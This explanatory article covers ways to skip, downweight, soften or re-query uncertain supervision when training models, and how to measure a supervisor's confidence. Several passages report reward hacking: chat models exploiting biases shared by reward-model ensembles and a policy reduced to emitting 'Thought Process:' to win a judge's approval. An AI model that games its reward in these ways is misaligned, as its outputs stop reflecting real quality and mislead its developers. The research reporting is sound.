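# Abstaining from Learning When the Supervisor Is Uncertain

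## What it means to decline a training update

Developers train machine learning models on the judgements of a supervisor, which can be a person who labels examples, a second model that scores answers, or an automatic check that accepts or rejects them. Training normally updates the model on every judgement, including those the supervisor was unsure about. Abstaining from learning means making no update on a case because the supervisor's judgement is too uncertain. Milder versions make a smaller or less definite update.

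Suppose five annotators compare two answers about whether a city should introduce rent control. Three prefer answer A, which lays out the arguments on both sides, and two prefer answer B, which opposes the policy. If the developers record only "A is better", the pair looks the same as one on which all five agreed. They can instead record the split, leave the pair out, or pay for more opinions. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly train reward models, which score answers in place of people, to predict the majority's choice, and that they filter out or downweight the items with the most disagreement.

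### How a judgement becomes an update

The simplest signal is a class label, such as "tumour present" for a scan. Training compares the label with the model's own probabilities through the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ and $q_k$ is the target. An ordinary label sets the target to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. Each training step changes the model's parameters so as to lower the loss, and the push on the raw score behind class $k$ works out at $q_k - p_k$. That push fades only as the probability nears the target, so an ordinary label goes on pressing toward certainty however doubtful the annotator felt.

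A preference pair, like the one on rent control, needs a further step, because nobody has given either answer a score. The usual device is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out as follows. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores, the margin:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

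The reward model learns its scores by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one. This is again cross-entropy, with two classes. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss over their labels is lowest when A scores about 0.41 higher than B. Training on the majority label alone has no such minimum. Even when A scores 3 higher, and the model already gives it a 95% chance of being preferred, training still pushes the scores further apart.

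Rewards work differently, since no target answer exists at all. The model, here called the policy $\pi_\theta$, writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, something scores it, and the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the response more likely. The advantage $A$ is the reward minus a baseline, often the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a verifier, such as a suite of tests, accepts one of four programs. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are +0.75 for the accepted program and −0.25 for each of the others. If one of the rejected programs was correct, the advantages should have been +0.5 for each of the two correct programs and −0.5 for each of the other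 two. The verifier's one mistake reversed the sign of the update on one program and changed its size on the other three. Giving a doubtful response a reward of zero does not abstain from learning, because zero is usually below the average and so makes the response less likely.

### Drop, shrink, soften or ask

Developers who doubt a supervisor's judgement have four broad choices. They can drop the case, which in reinforcement learning means removing the response from the loss so that it produces no gradient (masking). They can shrink the update by giving the case a weight below one. They can soften the target. If five votes split three to two, for example, they can replace "A is better" with "60% A, 40% B", which has the same effect as entering each vote separately. Or they can send the case to a second supervisor, which is usually more expensive.

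The formulas above show how much these choices differ. The table gives the push on the margin for the rent-control pair, first for a model that already assigns A a 60% chance of being preferred, then for one that assigns it 95%.

| Treatment | Target for A | Push at 60% | Push at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label, full weight | 100% | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| Drop | none | 0 | 0 |
| Shrink to one fifth | 100% | +0.08 | +0.01 |
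| Soften | 60% | 0 | −0.35 |
| Ask | up to the second judge | 0 until the answer comes | 0 until the answer comes |

For the first model, dropping the pair and softening its label have the same effect. The second model is overconfident, so a soft label pulls it back toward the real split, while dropping the pair leaves it as overconfident as before. Shrinking the update still pushes the model toward certainty, but more slowly.

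*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought human preferences into modern reinforcement learning, combines several of these choices. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. When a person judged two clips equally good, the training target was 50/50. When a person could not compare them, the researchers left the pair out of the data. They also chose to ask about the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, because they expected more uncertainty there, though in some tasks this made the results worse.

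*GreenRFM* (2026), a study of models that read CT scans, compared five ways of training on uncertain labels. A language model first turned written reports into labels of "present", "absent" or "uncertain". The treatments of the uncertain labels included masking them, setting them to 50/50, and counting them as "absent" at a weight of 0.3. The choice made little difference to average accuracy in the first stage of training, where the AUC stayed between 0.860 and 0.871. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a scan with the finding above one without it. Randomly flipping 40% of the definite labels did far more harm, cutting the AUC from 0.856 to 0.529. Computing an AUC requires a yes or no for every scan it counts, so it is a poor measure of how the models behave where the truth itself is in doubt.

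### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe any rule for leaving cases out. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define them for a classifier that may decline to answer. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the rule keeps a case and 0 if it rejects it, and let $\ell$ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{coverage} = E[g], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell\, g]}{E[g]}.$$

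For training, $g$ marks the cases on which the model receives an update, and $\ell$ marks the wrong labels. Suppose 120 of 1,000 preference pairs have the wrong label. A developer drops the 300 pairs with the lowest confidence, which removes 80 wrong labels but also 220 correct ones. Coverage is then 70%, and selective risk falls from 12% to 5.7% (40 out of 700).

How much a model gains by abstaining depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered every image, but only 0.9% of the time when it answered just the 79% on which it was most confident. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains that a developer can either fix the risk and maximize coverage or fix the coverage and minimize risk.

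Neither coverage nor selective risk shows which topics the rejected cases concern. If 60 of the 1,000 pairs concern disputed policies and the filter removes 55 of them, coverage on those questions is 8%, while overall coverage is still 70%. Calculating selective risk also requires treating every label as either right or wrong, and it is hard to say which the majority's verdict on rent control would be.

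Most writing on abstention is about models that decline to answer a user, rather than about declining a training update. TruthRL, one of the methods that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews, gives separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors, so that the model learns to say "I don't know". Dropping a case from training does not teach the model to abstain, and it may still answer that question with complete confidence.

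### Mislabelled, hard and contested cases

A low confidence score can have different causes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs whose labels people have since rechecked. All 66 classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 images wrong. Among those for which the recheck reached a settled verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole collection. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are what a search for difficult images is meant to find. The images with the lowest average classifier confidence in their labels were mostly the same ones.

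So a mislabelled photograph and a hard one, meaning one with a right answer that the supervisor or the learner often misses, can both rank at the bottom of the same list. The mislabelled photograph needs a new label, or removal if it can't be relabelled, but removing the hard one loses an example of what the classifiers have yet to learn.

Other cases are contested, meaning that competent judges still disagree after careful thought. In *GreenRFM*, Chinese radiologists reread scans that a public dataset had labelled positive for hiatal hernia and, following local reporting practice, judged only 33.9% reportable. The two groups use different thresholds for reporting a hernia, so they could disagree without anyone misreading a scan. A new label would only replace one convention with another. A soft label, or a separate label for each hospital, describes the situation better. A score that gives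 0.6 to the wrongly labelled photograph, the object no classifier can name and the hernia cannot distinguish between them.

Disagreement between ratings does not always mean that a case is contested. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange ("Hello", followed by an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude, a response with no preference behind it, and recommend excluding or downweighting it. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. That answer can reasonably be read as balanced or evasive, and the ratings carry some information about which consideration mattered more to the annotator at the time.

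Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make finer distinctions among annotation problems in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. An annotator may have ignored the instructions, or the instructions may be unclear. The item may hold too little information, or the answer may depend on personal values. The annotator may also be the wrong kind of judge for the task, as when an AI system supplies "human" preferences. Retraining annotators helps if they ignored the instructions, but not if the instructions are unclear. Yet Harvey and colleagues point to project managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

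Agreement among labellers can also mislead. In *AdaptEvo* (2026), four people labelled each of 3,395 training cases, and a language model then assessed whether the final label and its rationale were supported. The model judged 27% of the unanimous cases ambiguous or unsupported, and it found support for 303 of the 709 cases on which the four people disagreed. The model may be wrong, so these figures are not error rates, but they show that filtering by agreement would keep noticeably different data from filtering by support.

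### Doubt that more evidence removes, and doubt that stays

The choice between softening a label and asking a better judge rests on an old distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data or a better judge would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data there is. The standard example, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses, is a fair coin toss, where no amount of study improves on a forecast of 50%.

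The rent-control vote contains both kinds of uncertainty. Five annotators drawn from an evenly divided population would vote three to two for A 31% of the time, and five drawn from a population where 80% prefer A would do so 20% of the time. Five votes therefore leave it quite unclear which population the annotators came from. Five hundred votes would estimate A's share to within about four percentage points and remove most of the epistemic uncertainty, but the disagreement would remain.

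Supervisors are often uncertain about cases that are not themselves ambiguous. In *GreenRFM*, a radiologist checked 565 of the labels and judged that 82 findings the language model had marked "uncertain" or missing were present. A stronger language model with six added rules raised agreement with the radiologist from 0.546 to 0.844, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rules came from mistakes in the same sample, so the gain on fresh reports may be smaller, but a better judge clearly resolved much of the apparent uncertainty.

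The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring both, notes that measuring something more about each case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For the hernia labels, if the record included the hospital, much of the randomness may become a predictable difference in convention. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs an example in which the standard measure classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, although no amount of training data reduces it. Young argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what kind of evidence one can collect. This matters when deciding whether to drop a case, because more votes from the same pool may be useless for a case that one question to a specialist would settle.

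### What happens to a case that training skips

The model will still answer users' questions about rent control after the rent-control pair is dropped. Its earlier training and the cases that stayed in the data will shape those answers.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give an approximate account of how this happens. For small steps, an update on one item shifts the model's verdict on another in proportion to how closely the two items' gradients align, whether or not the second item was in the batch. Their experiments with code show that the effect can be large. They rewarded models for calling a program buggy when the model also supplied an input that exposed the bug. When this reward was large enough, two models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy too, even though the training data included correct programs and the models were rewarded for calling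 them correct. If training skips a case, that case has no update of its own to counteract such a shift.

Good performance on clear cases is not much of a guide to performance on the rest. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 human judgements per item, in which models were almost perfect on the items where people agreed and no better than chance on those where they disagreed.

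The central question about abstention is how it affects a model's behaviour on contested and hard cases, which a confidence filter is most likely to remove. Suppose annotators agree most readily about factual questions, where a firm answer beats a hedged one. A model that learns only from answer pairs on these questions may well give a firm answer on rent control too, even though three of the five annotators preferred the answer that laid out both sides.

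## Measuring how sure the supervisor is

A filter that drops uncertain cases needs a measure of the supervisor's confidence. Annotators, reward models and language models acting as judges provide different measures, and a low score can reflect divided opinion, gaps in a model's knowledge or arbitrary effects of training. Automatic verifiers usually provide no measure; a test suite, for example, accepts or rejects a program without indicating how close the decision was.

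### Six signals

Agreement among annotators is the simplest signal. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) computes it as the share of annotators who voted with the majority, which is 60% for the rent-control pair. Five votes, as in that example, give only a rough measure of how divided people are.

Developers can ask a language model acting as judge for its confidence as a percentage, read the probability it gives to each verdict, or ask for a verdict repeatedly and count the results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had a judge compare two answers eight times in each order and took the majority verdict. A vote of nine to seven would be an obvious sign of doubt. Both orders are needed because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine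 judges tested leaned toward whichever answer came first, although the prompt told them not to.

The margin between a reward model's scores for two responses takes no extra computation. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this margin into a probability that one response is preferred, and confidence is that probability's distance from 50%. But a probability of 60% can mean either that the model has learned how people divide on the question or that its training data included almost nothing similar.

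To separate these cases, developers can train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and measure how far their scores spread. For $K$ models with average score $\bar r$, the spread is the standard deviation

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}.$$

Disagreement among the models' scores is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, since more data should bring the scores together. Versions that need less compute share one large language model and vary a small part of it. Some train several output layers ("heads") or several small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters). Others switch off random units each time the model scores an answer (Monte Carlo dropout).

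Another approach measures how far a case lies from the training data. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a vector $z$ before scoring it. A Bayesian linear head, which treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain, gives the uncertainty

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top.$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, where $z^+$ is the preferred answer and $z^-$ is the other, and the constant term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty is large when $z$ points in a direction along which the two answers in a training pair rarely differed. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related calculation to whole pairs of answers and sends the uncertain pairs to a stronger judge.

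In conformal prediction, developers measure how far a model's predictions miss on cases it did not train on, then find the interval width that would have contained the correct value in, say, 90% of those cases. They put intervals of that width around new predictions, or scale the width case by case, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does for individual rewards. The 90% is an average over cases like the ones they measured. If one case in six concerns a disputed policy, intervals that contain the correct value in 98% of the other cases and only half of the disputed ones still reach 90% overall.

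### An offset that looks like doubt

The spread of an ensemble has a flaw when developers compute it for single answers. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding any amount $C(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ changes nothing:

$$\sigma\big((r_A + C(x)) - (r_B + C(x))\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The training loss stays the same too. Nothing in the preference data fixes $C(x)$, so each member of an ensemble can settle on a different value. Suppose three reward models score the rent-control answers like this:

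| | Answer A | Answer B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Model 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 0 |

All three models give answer A a 73% chance of being preferred, but a filter based on the spread of A's scores would drop the pair as highly uncertain. Xu and colleagues point out that even infinite preference data would not remove this ambiguity in the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues add that it makes the median or minimum of an ensemble's scores meaningless.

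The simplest remedy is to measure the spread of the margin instead of the spread of the scores; here the margin's spread is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to $(r^+ + r^-)^2$, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. Model 2's penalty would be 81 units for scores of 5 and 4, and zero for 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same margin. Xu and colleagues avoid the offset by training a model that reads both answers and gives one number for the pair. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the scale.

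### What the RewardUQ comparison found

Most studies of uncertain reward models use one method of measuring uncertainty. In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compared four: an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. They trained each on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known winners. They started from either general-purpose Qwen 3 language models or versions that other developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

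Each method puts an interval around each answer's score. Yang and colleagues count a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. With $w$ for the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, and CT and CF for the shares that are confident and true or confident and false, their main score is

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + \alpha w}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

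Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly and 200 incorrectly, and is confident in its ranking of 400 of the correct pairs and 40 of the incorrect ones. Its score is 0.37. If a developer trained only on the confident pairs, coverage would be 44% and selective risk 9.1%, compared with an error rate of 20% on all the pairs.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads both leave the underlying language model unchanged, and they did much better when that model was already a reward model. When it was a general-purpose model, they fell behind the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust more of the network. Scores also improved less and less as models grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.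 They suggest that much of the earlier work, which mostly started from general-purpose models, could have obtained better uncertainty estimates by changing the starting model.

The overlap test relies on the spread of individual scores, so the offset can affect it. Yang and colleagues include the centring penalty for the ensembles and call it crucial, though their search for the best settings turned it off for several of the ensembles of heads. They did not use the uncertainty estimates to train a language model. Every RewardBench pair has a known winner, so the comparison shows how well the methods flag mistakes on settled questions, but not how they treat questions on which people disagree.

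### Testing a signal

Developers can test any of these signals on cases with trusted answers. They sort the cases by confidence, divide them into bins, and measure the accuracy in each bin. For a filter, it is enough that accuracy falls as confidence falls. A soft label needs more: if the supervisor says 70%, it should be right about 70% of the time. The usual summary of that match is the expected calibration error,

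$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ cases fall in bin $m$. If a tenth of the cases have an average confidence of 95% but an accuracy of 80%, that bin adds only 0.015 to the total. A low overall figure can therefore hide a serious problem in one bin. All four methods in *RewardUQ* stayed below 0.10. Preference data needs one extra step, because datasets usually list the preferred answer first. Unless the developer counts each pair in both orders, "the first answer wins" is always the right prediction.

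The next step is to repeat the test on data unlike the training set. Xu and colleagues trained a model on one preference dataset and tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects small changes in content despite differences in style. When they split each benchmark into tenths by uncertainty, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Average uncertainty was also higher on both benchmarks than on the training data, so their measure gave some warning on unfamiliar data. A margin may not provide that warning. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a leading reward model of the ordinary kind chose the right answer only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

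A test on familiar data can miss such failures. Eisenstein and colleagues trained the same language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy, giving 25 for each task and model size. On held-out summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

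Verifiers need retesting during training as well, because the answers they check keep changing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a language model checked answers without a reference solution. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A single accuracy figure would not show these differences, so developers who care about hard cases should measure accuracy by difficulty as well as by confidence.

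### Disputed pairs that look certain

Accuracy is a poor test for contested cases, since they may have no right answer. Developers can instead check whether a signal separates pairs of answers on which people disagree from pairs on which they agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets that kept every annotator's vote: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They called a pair disputed if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them were indifferent or had only slight preferences. This definition covered 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

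Most of these disputes did not come from annotators' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined samples by hand and often found several causes for one dispute. The length of the answers contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an unclear request contributed to about a fifth in each. Errors in an answer, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

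They then trained reward models from an eight-billion-parameter language model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also asked a language model judge to pick a winner or declare a tie. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner, and the average gap between the two scores in a pair for a reward model trained on averaged ratings from one to five.

| Type of pair | Score gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge picks a winner, MultiPref | Judge picks a winner, HelpSteer2 |
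|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disputed | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The reward model and the judge both detected ties to some extent. But where annotators held strong and opposite preferences, the judge picked a winner as often as on pairs where they agreed, and the reward model's score gap was only about 15% smaller.

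Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a small margin identifies the strongly disputed pairs, using the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, so a filter that dropped the smallest margins would have caught slightly fewer of these pairs than one that dropped pairs at random. Training on every vote instead of the majority label did not help. On MultiPref, the model became less confident in general, with average confidence on agreed pairs falling from 79% to 67%, but the AUC also fell, from 0.46 to 0.44.

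Models that predict a range of opinion did better. One predicts how likely an answer is to receive each rating from one to five from annotators, and treats the answer as divisive if both a one and a five are likely. It reached an AUC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2, meaning it ranks a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one about two times in three. This is useful, but it would still miss many disputed pairs and flag many undisputed ones.

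An experiment on a simpler task seems to point the other way. Anand and colleagues trained classifiers on the majority labels of social media posts that people had rated for offensiveness or hate speech. Confidence was lower on the posts that divided annotators, with correlations between confidence and agreement of 0.37 to 0.45 in three datasets. However, they define confidence as the probability the classifier gives to the majority label, averaged over training. A classifier that gives a high probability to the minority's answer therefore counts as unconfident. Computing this number for a new post requires the annotators' votes, so the result does not show that a filter could find contested posts without them.

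Later evidence on judges mostly supports Zhang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues (2025), cited by Kohli, found that language model judges are poorly calibrated on items where human annotators disagree. In Kohli's experiment, nine judges classified how the two sentences in a pair relate to each other, using 1,000 pairs each labelled by 100 people. The judges disagreed more with one another on pairs that divided people, but the rank correlation was only 0.30, so disagreement within a panel of judges is a weak guide to disagreement among people.

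### Supervisors that share a mistake

Ensembles and panels both rely on different supervisors making different mistakes. Suppose each supervisor's score is

$$r_m = r^* + b + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $r^*$ is the score it should give, $b$ is a bias that all the supervisors share, and $\varepsilon_m$ is an error of its own. Averaging many scores removes the separate errors and leaves $b$ untouched. The spread measures only the separate errors, so a group with a large shared bias can look perfectly sure. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this for reinforcement learning. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward. If the models share errors, the language model continues to exploit them.

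Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models gave better results than single ones, especially when each member came from a separately pretrained language model. But when they trained a chat model against such an ensemble, about 50% of its answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. In each case all the reward models scored the change favourably, so the spread of their scores didn't reveal the problem. Subtracting the spread from the average score, which should penalise doubtful answers, made little difference compared with using the average alone.

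Kohli measured how much independent information a panel provides. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between any two of them, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The nine judges, from seven model families, had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. However many similar judges a developer added, the total would stay below 2.6. Choosing one judge from each family did not help, and asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. Panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, by Kohli's estimate.

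Kohli counts a judge as wrong when it differs from the majority of the 100 people, so on a closely divided item an "error" may mean siding with a large minority. That cannot explain the whole effect, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges also shared a bias. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were that two sentences contradicted each other, although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items.

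A single verifier's errors can also be correlated across the answers it checks. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, although the problem's difficulty may account for part of this. By the formula above, eight such verdicts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. A verifier that cannot read the format of a correct answer may well reject all eight, so its consistency is not evidence that it is right.

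Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than how often they occur. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Errors that depend on a feature of the response are more dangerous, because the model being trained can learn to produce that feature. In one experiment, the judge tended to accept responses that began as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the model's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:". Asking such a judge repeatedly would only have produced the same approval.

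Unanimous verdicts are still more likely to be correct. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 28% of the majority verdicts on all the items. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. A developer who kept only the unanimous items would remove most of the wrong labels but train on the remaining 29 as if they were certain. The developer would need a check from outside the panel to distinguish those 29 from the 290 correct labels, because the judges agreed unanimously on both.

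## Deciding when to abstain

A confidence score ranks cases, but the developer still has to choose a cut-off. C. K. Chow worked out the oldest rule for choosing one in 1957, for machines that read printed characters and could leave unclear ones unread.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a refusal costs $c$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the most probable answer has probability $p$, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. Answering is therefore no more expensive than refusing when

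$$1 - p \le c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge 1 - c.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two classes and $c = 0.2$. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of that class is above 80%, answers "negative" if it is below 20%, and abstains in between. The classifier only has to place the probability in the correct range, so it doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%.

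With two classes, $c$ must be below one half for refusal to make sense, since a random guess costs only one half on average. A right answer can also have a cost or a benefit of its own. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives separate symbols to the costs of a correct prediction, a rejection and an error, $C_c$, $C_r$ and $C_e$. The same comparison then gives

$$p \ge \frac{C_e - C_r}{C_e - C_c}.$$

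### From answers to updates

The rule carries over to training with little change. Suppose an update on a correct label improves the model by $g$, an update on a wrong label harms it by $h$, and skipping the case does neither. Updating is worthwhile on average when $pg - (1-p)h > 0$, or

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

This is the general formula above with losses of $-g$ for a right update, 0 for skipping and $h$ for a wrong update. If a wrong update does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and the learner should skip a label that has a 60% chance of being right.

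Neither $g$ nor $h$ is easy to measure, because both are changes in how the model behaves later, and one update can help on some questions and harm on others. In practice the developer has to guess the ratio between $g$ and $h$ and use that guess to determine how much data to keep.

### Why a doubtful label is still worth something

There is a strong argument for not abstaining at all. Take a label with two possible values, such as "A is better" or "B is better", and let $v$ be the update that the correct label would produce. If the wrong label produces the opposite update, the average update is

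$$p\,v + (1-p)(-v) = (2p-1)\,v.$$

For any $p$ above 50%, the label pushes the model in the right direction on average. A label that is right 60% of the time has a fifth of the strength of one that is always right, and a label that is right 90% of the time has four fifths. Out of 100 pairs with 60% labels, about 60 push the model in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one, so dropping them all loses a net of about 20 pushes in the right direction.

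Cross-entropy updates vary in size, but the argument still holds. If labels are right 60% of the time, the updates cancel out once the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. The model stays there, so it still favors the correct answer, though less confidently than it could.

With more than two classes, labels can be good enough to learn from even when most of them are wrong. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves that the network with the lowest expected cross-entropy on noisy labels classifies every input correctly if and only if, for each class, the correct label is more frequent than any single wrong one. With ten classes, for example, labels that are right 40% of the time are enough if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, but even 45% is too low if all the errors fall on one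 wrong class.

Abstaining discards information, so a developer needs a reason to do it. One reason is asymmetric harm. Wrongly labeling a dangerous dose of a drug as safe may do far more damage than a correct "safe" label does good, in which case the threshold $h/(g+h)$ rises well above 50%.

Bad calibration can also be a reason to abstain. The argument depends on the true probability $p$ that a label is right, not the one the supervisor reports. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time. Its labels there would have a strength of $2 \times 0.466 - 1 \approx -0.07$, and more of them would push the model being trained further in the wrong direction. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that the supervisor makes consistently. Gui and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A supervisor that is right on 90% of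 cases overall but wrong on most cases about one topic breaks that assumption, and the model learns the wrong answer on that topic.

The third reason is variance. A label with a 60% chance of being right has an average push of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98, almost five times as large. The majority of three such labels is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Errors will largely cancel out for a developer with thousands of similar cases, but they may not for one with three cases on a rare subject. The theorem above concerns the expected loss, which assumes unlimited data, and Gui and colleagues point out that a large network can memorise a finite set of wrong labels. A smaller update also reduces the variance, without reducing coverage.

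All of this assumes that the update has a correct direction. On the rent-control pair, 60% is the share of annotators who preferred answer A, not the chance that A is correct. Keeping every vote teaches the model that split, which may be what the developer wants. Here $g$ and $h$ have no clear meaning, because three of the annotators would call an update toward A a gain and the other two would call it a loss.

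### Fixing the error rate instead of the cost

Developers who can't quantify the harm of a wrong update can use selective classification, which means setting a target for selective risk and maximising coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer this approach because such harm is often hard to measure, and give the example of an autopilot that has to decide when to disengage.

Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, prove that the two approaches share the same optimal strategies and derive the relation between the rejection cost and the target risk. Suppose labels are right 95% of the time for 500 pairs, 80% of the time for 300, and 60% of the time for 200. Chow's rule with $c = 0.3$ keeps the first two groups, which contain 85 wrong labels out of 800. A developer who asked for the highest coverage with a selective risk of at most 85/800 (about 10.6%) would keep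 the same 800 pairs.

But a target for the average error rate only loosely limits the error rate among the last cases accepted. A fifth of the labels in the second group are wrong, which is twice the target, and the group is accepted only because the first group has so few errors. A fixed target therefore admits worse labels when a dataset contains more easy cases.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how far the error rate can fall when the labels contain no mistakes and some classifier in the set under consideration is perfect. Their rule finds every classifier that fits the training data and rejects any new case on which those classifiers disagree. Suppose the task is to label numbers as low or high with a single cut-off, and in the training data the largest low number is 3 and the smallest high number is 5. Any cut-off between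 3 and 5 fits, so the rule rejects the numbers in between and answers the rest. The rule never answers wrongly, because the true cut-off is one of those that fit.

If the set of classifiers is finite, the share of rejected cases shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ as the number of training cases $m$ grows. An infinite set may have no such guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct an example in which any method that guarantees zero errors for linear classifiers must reject every case.

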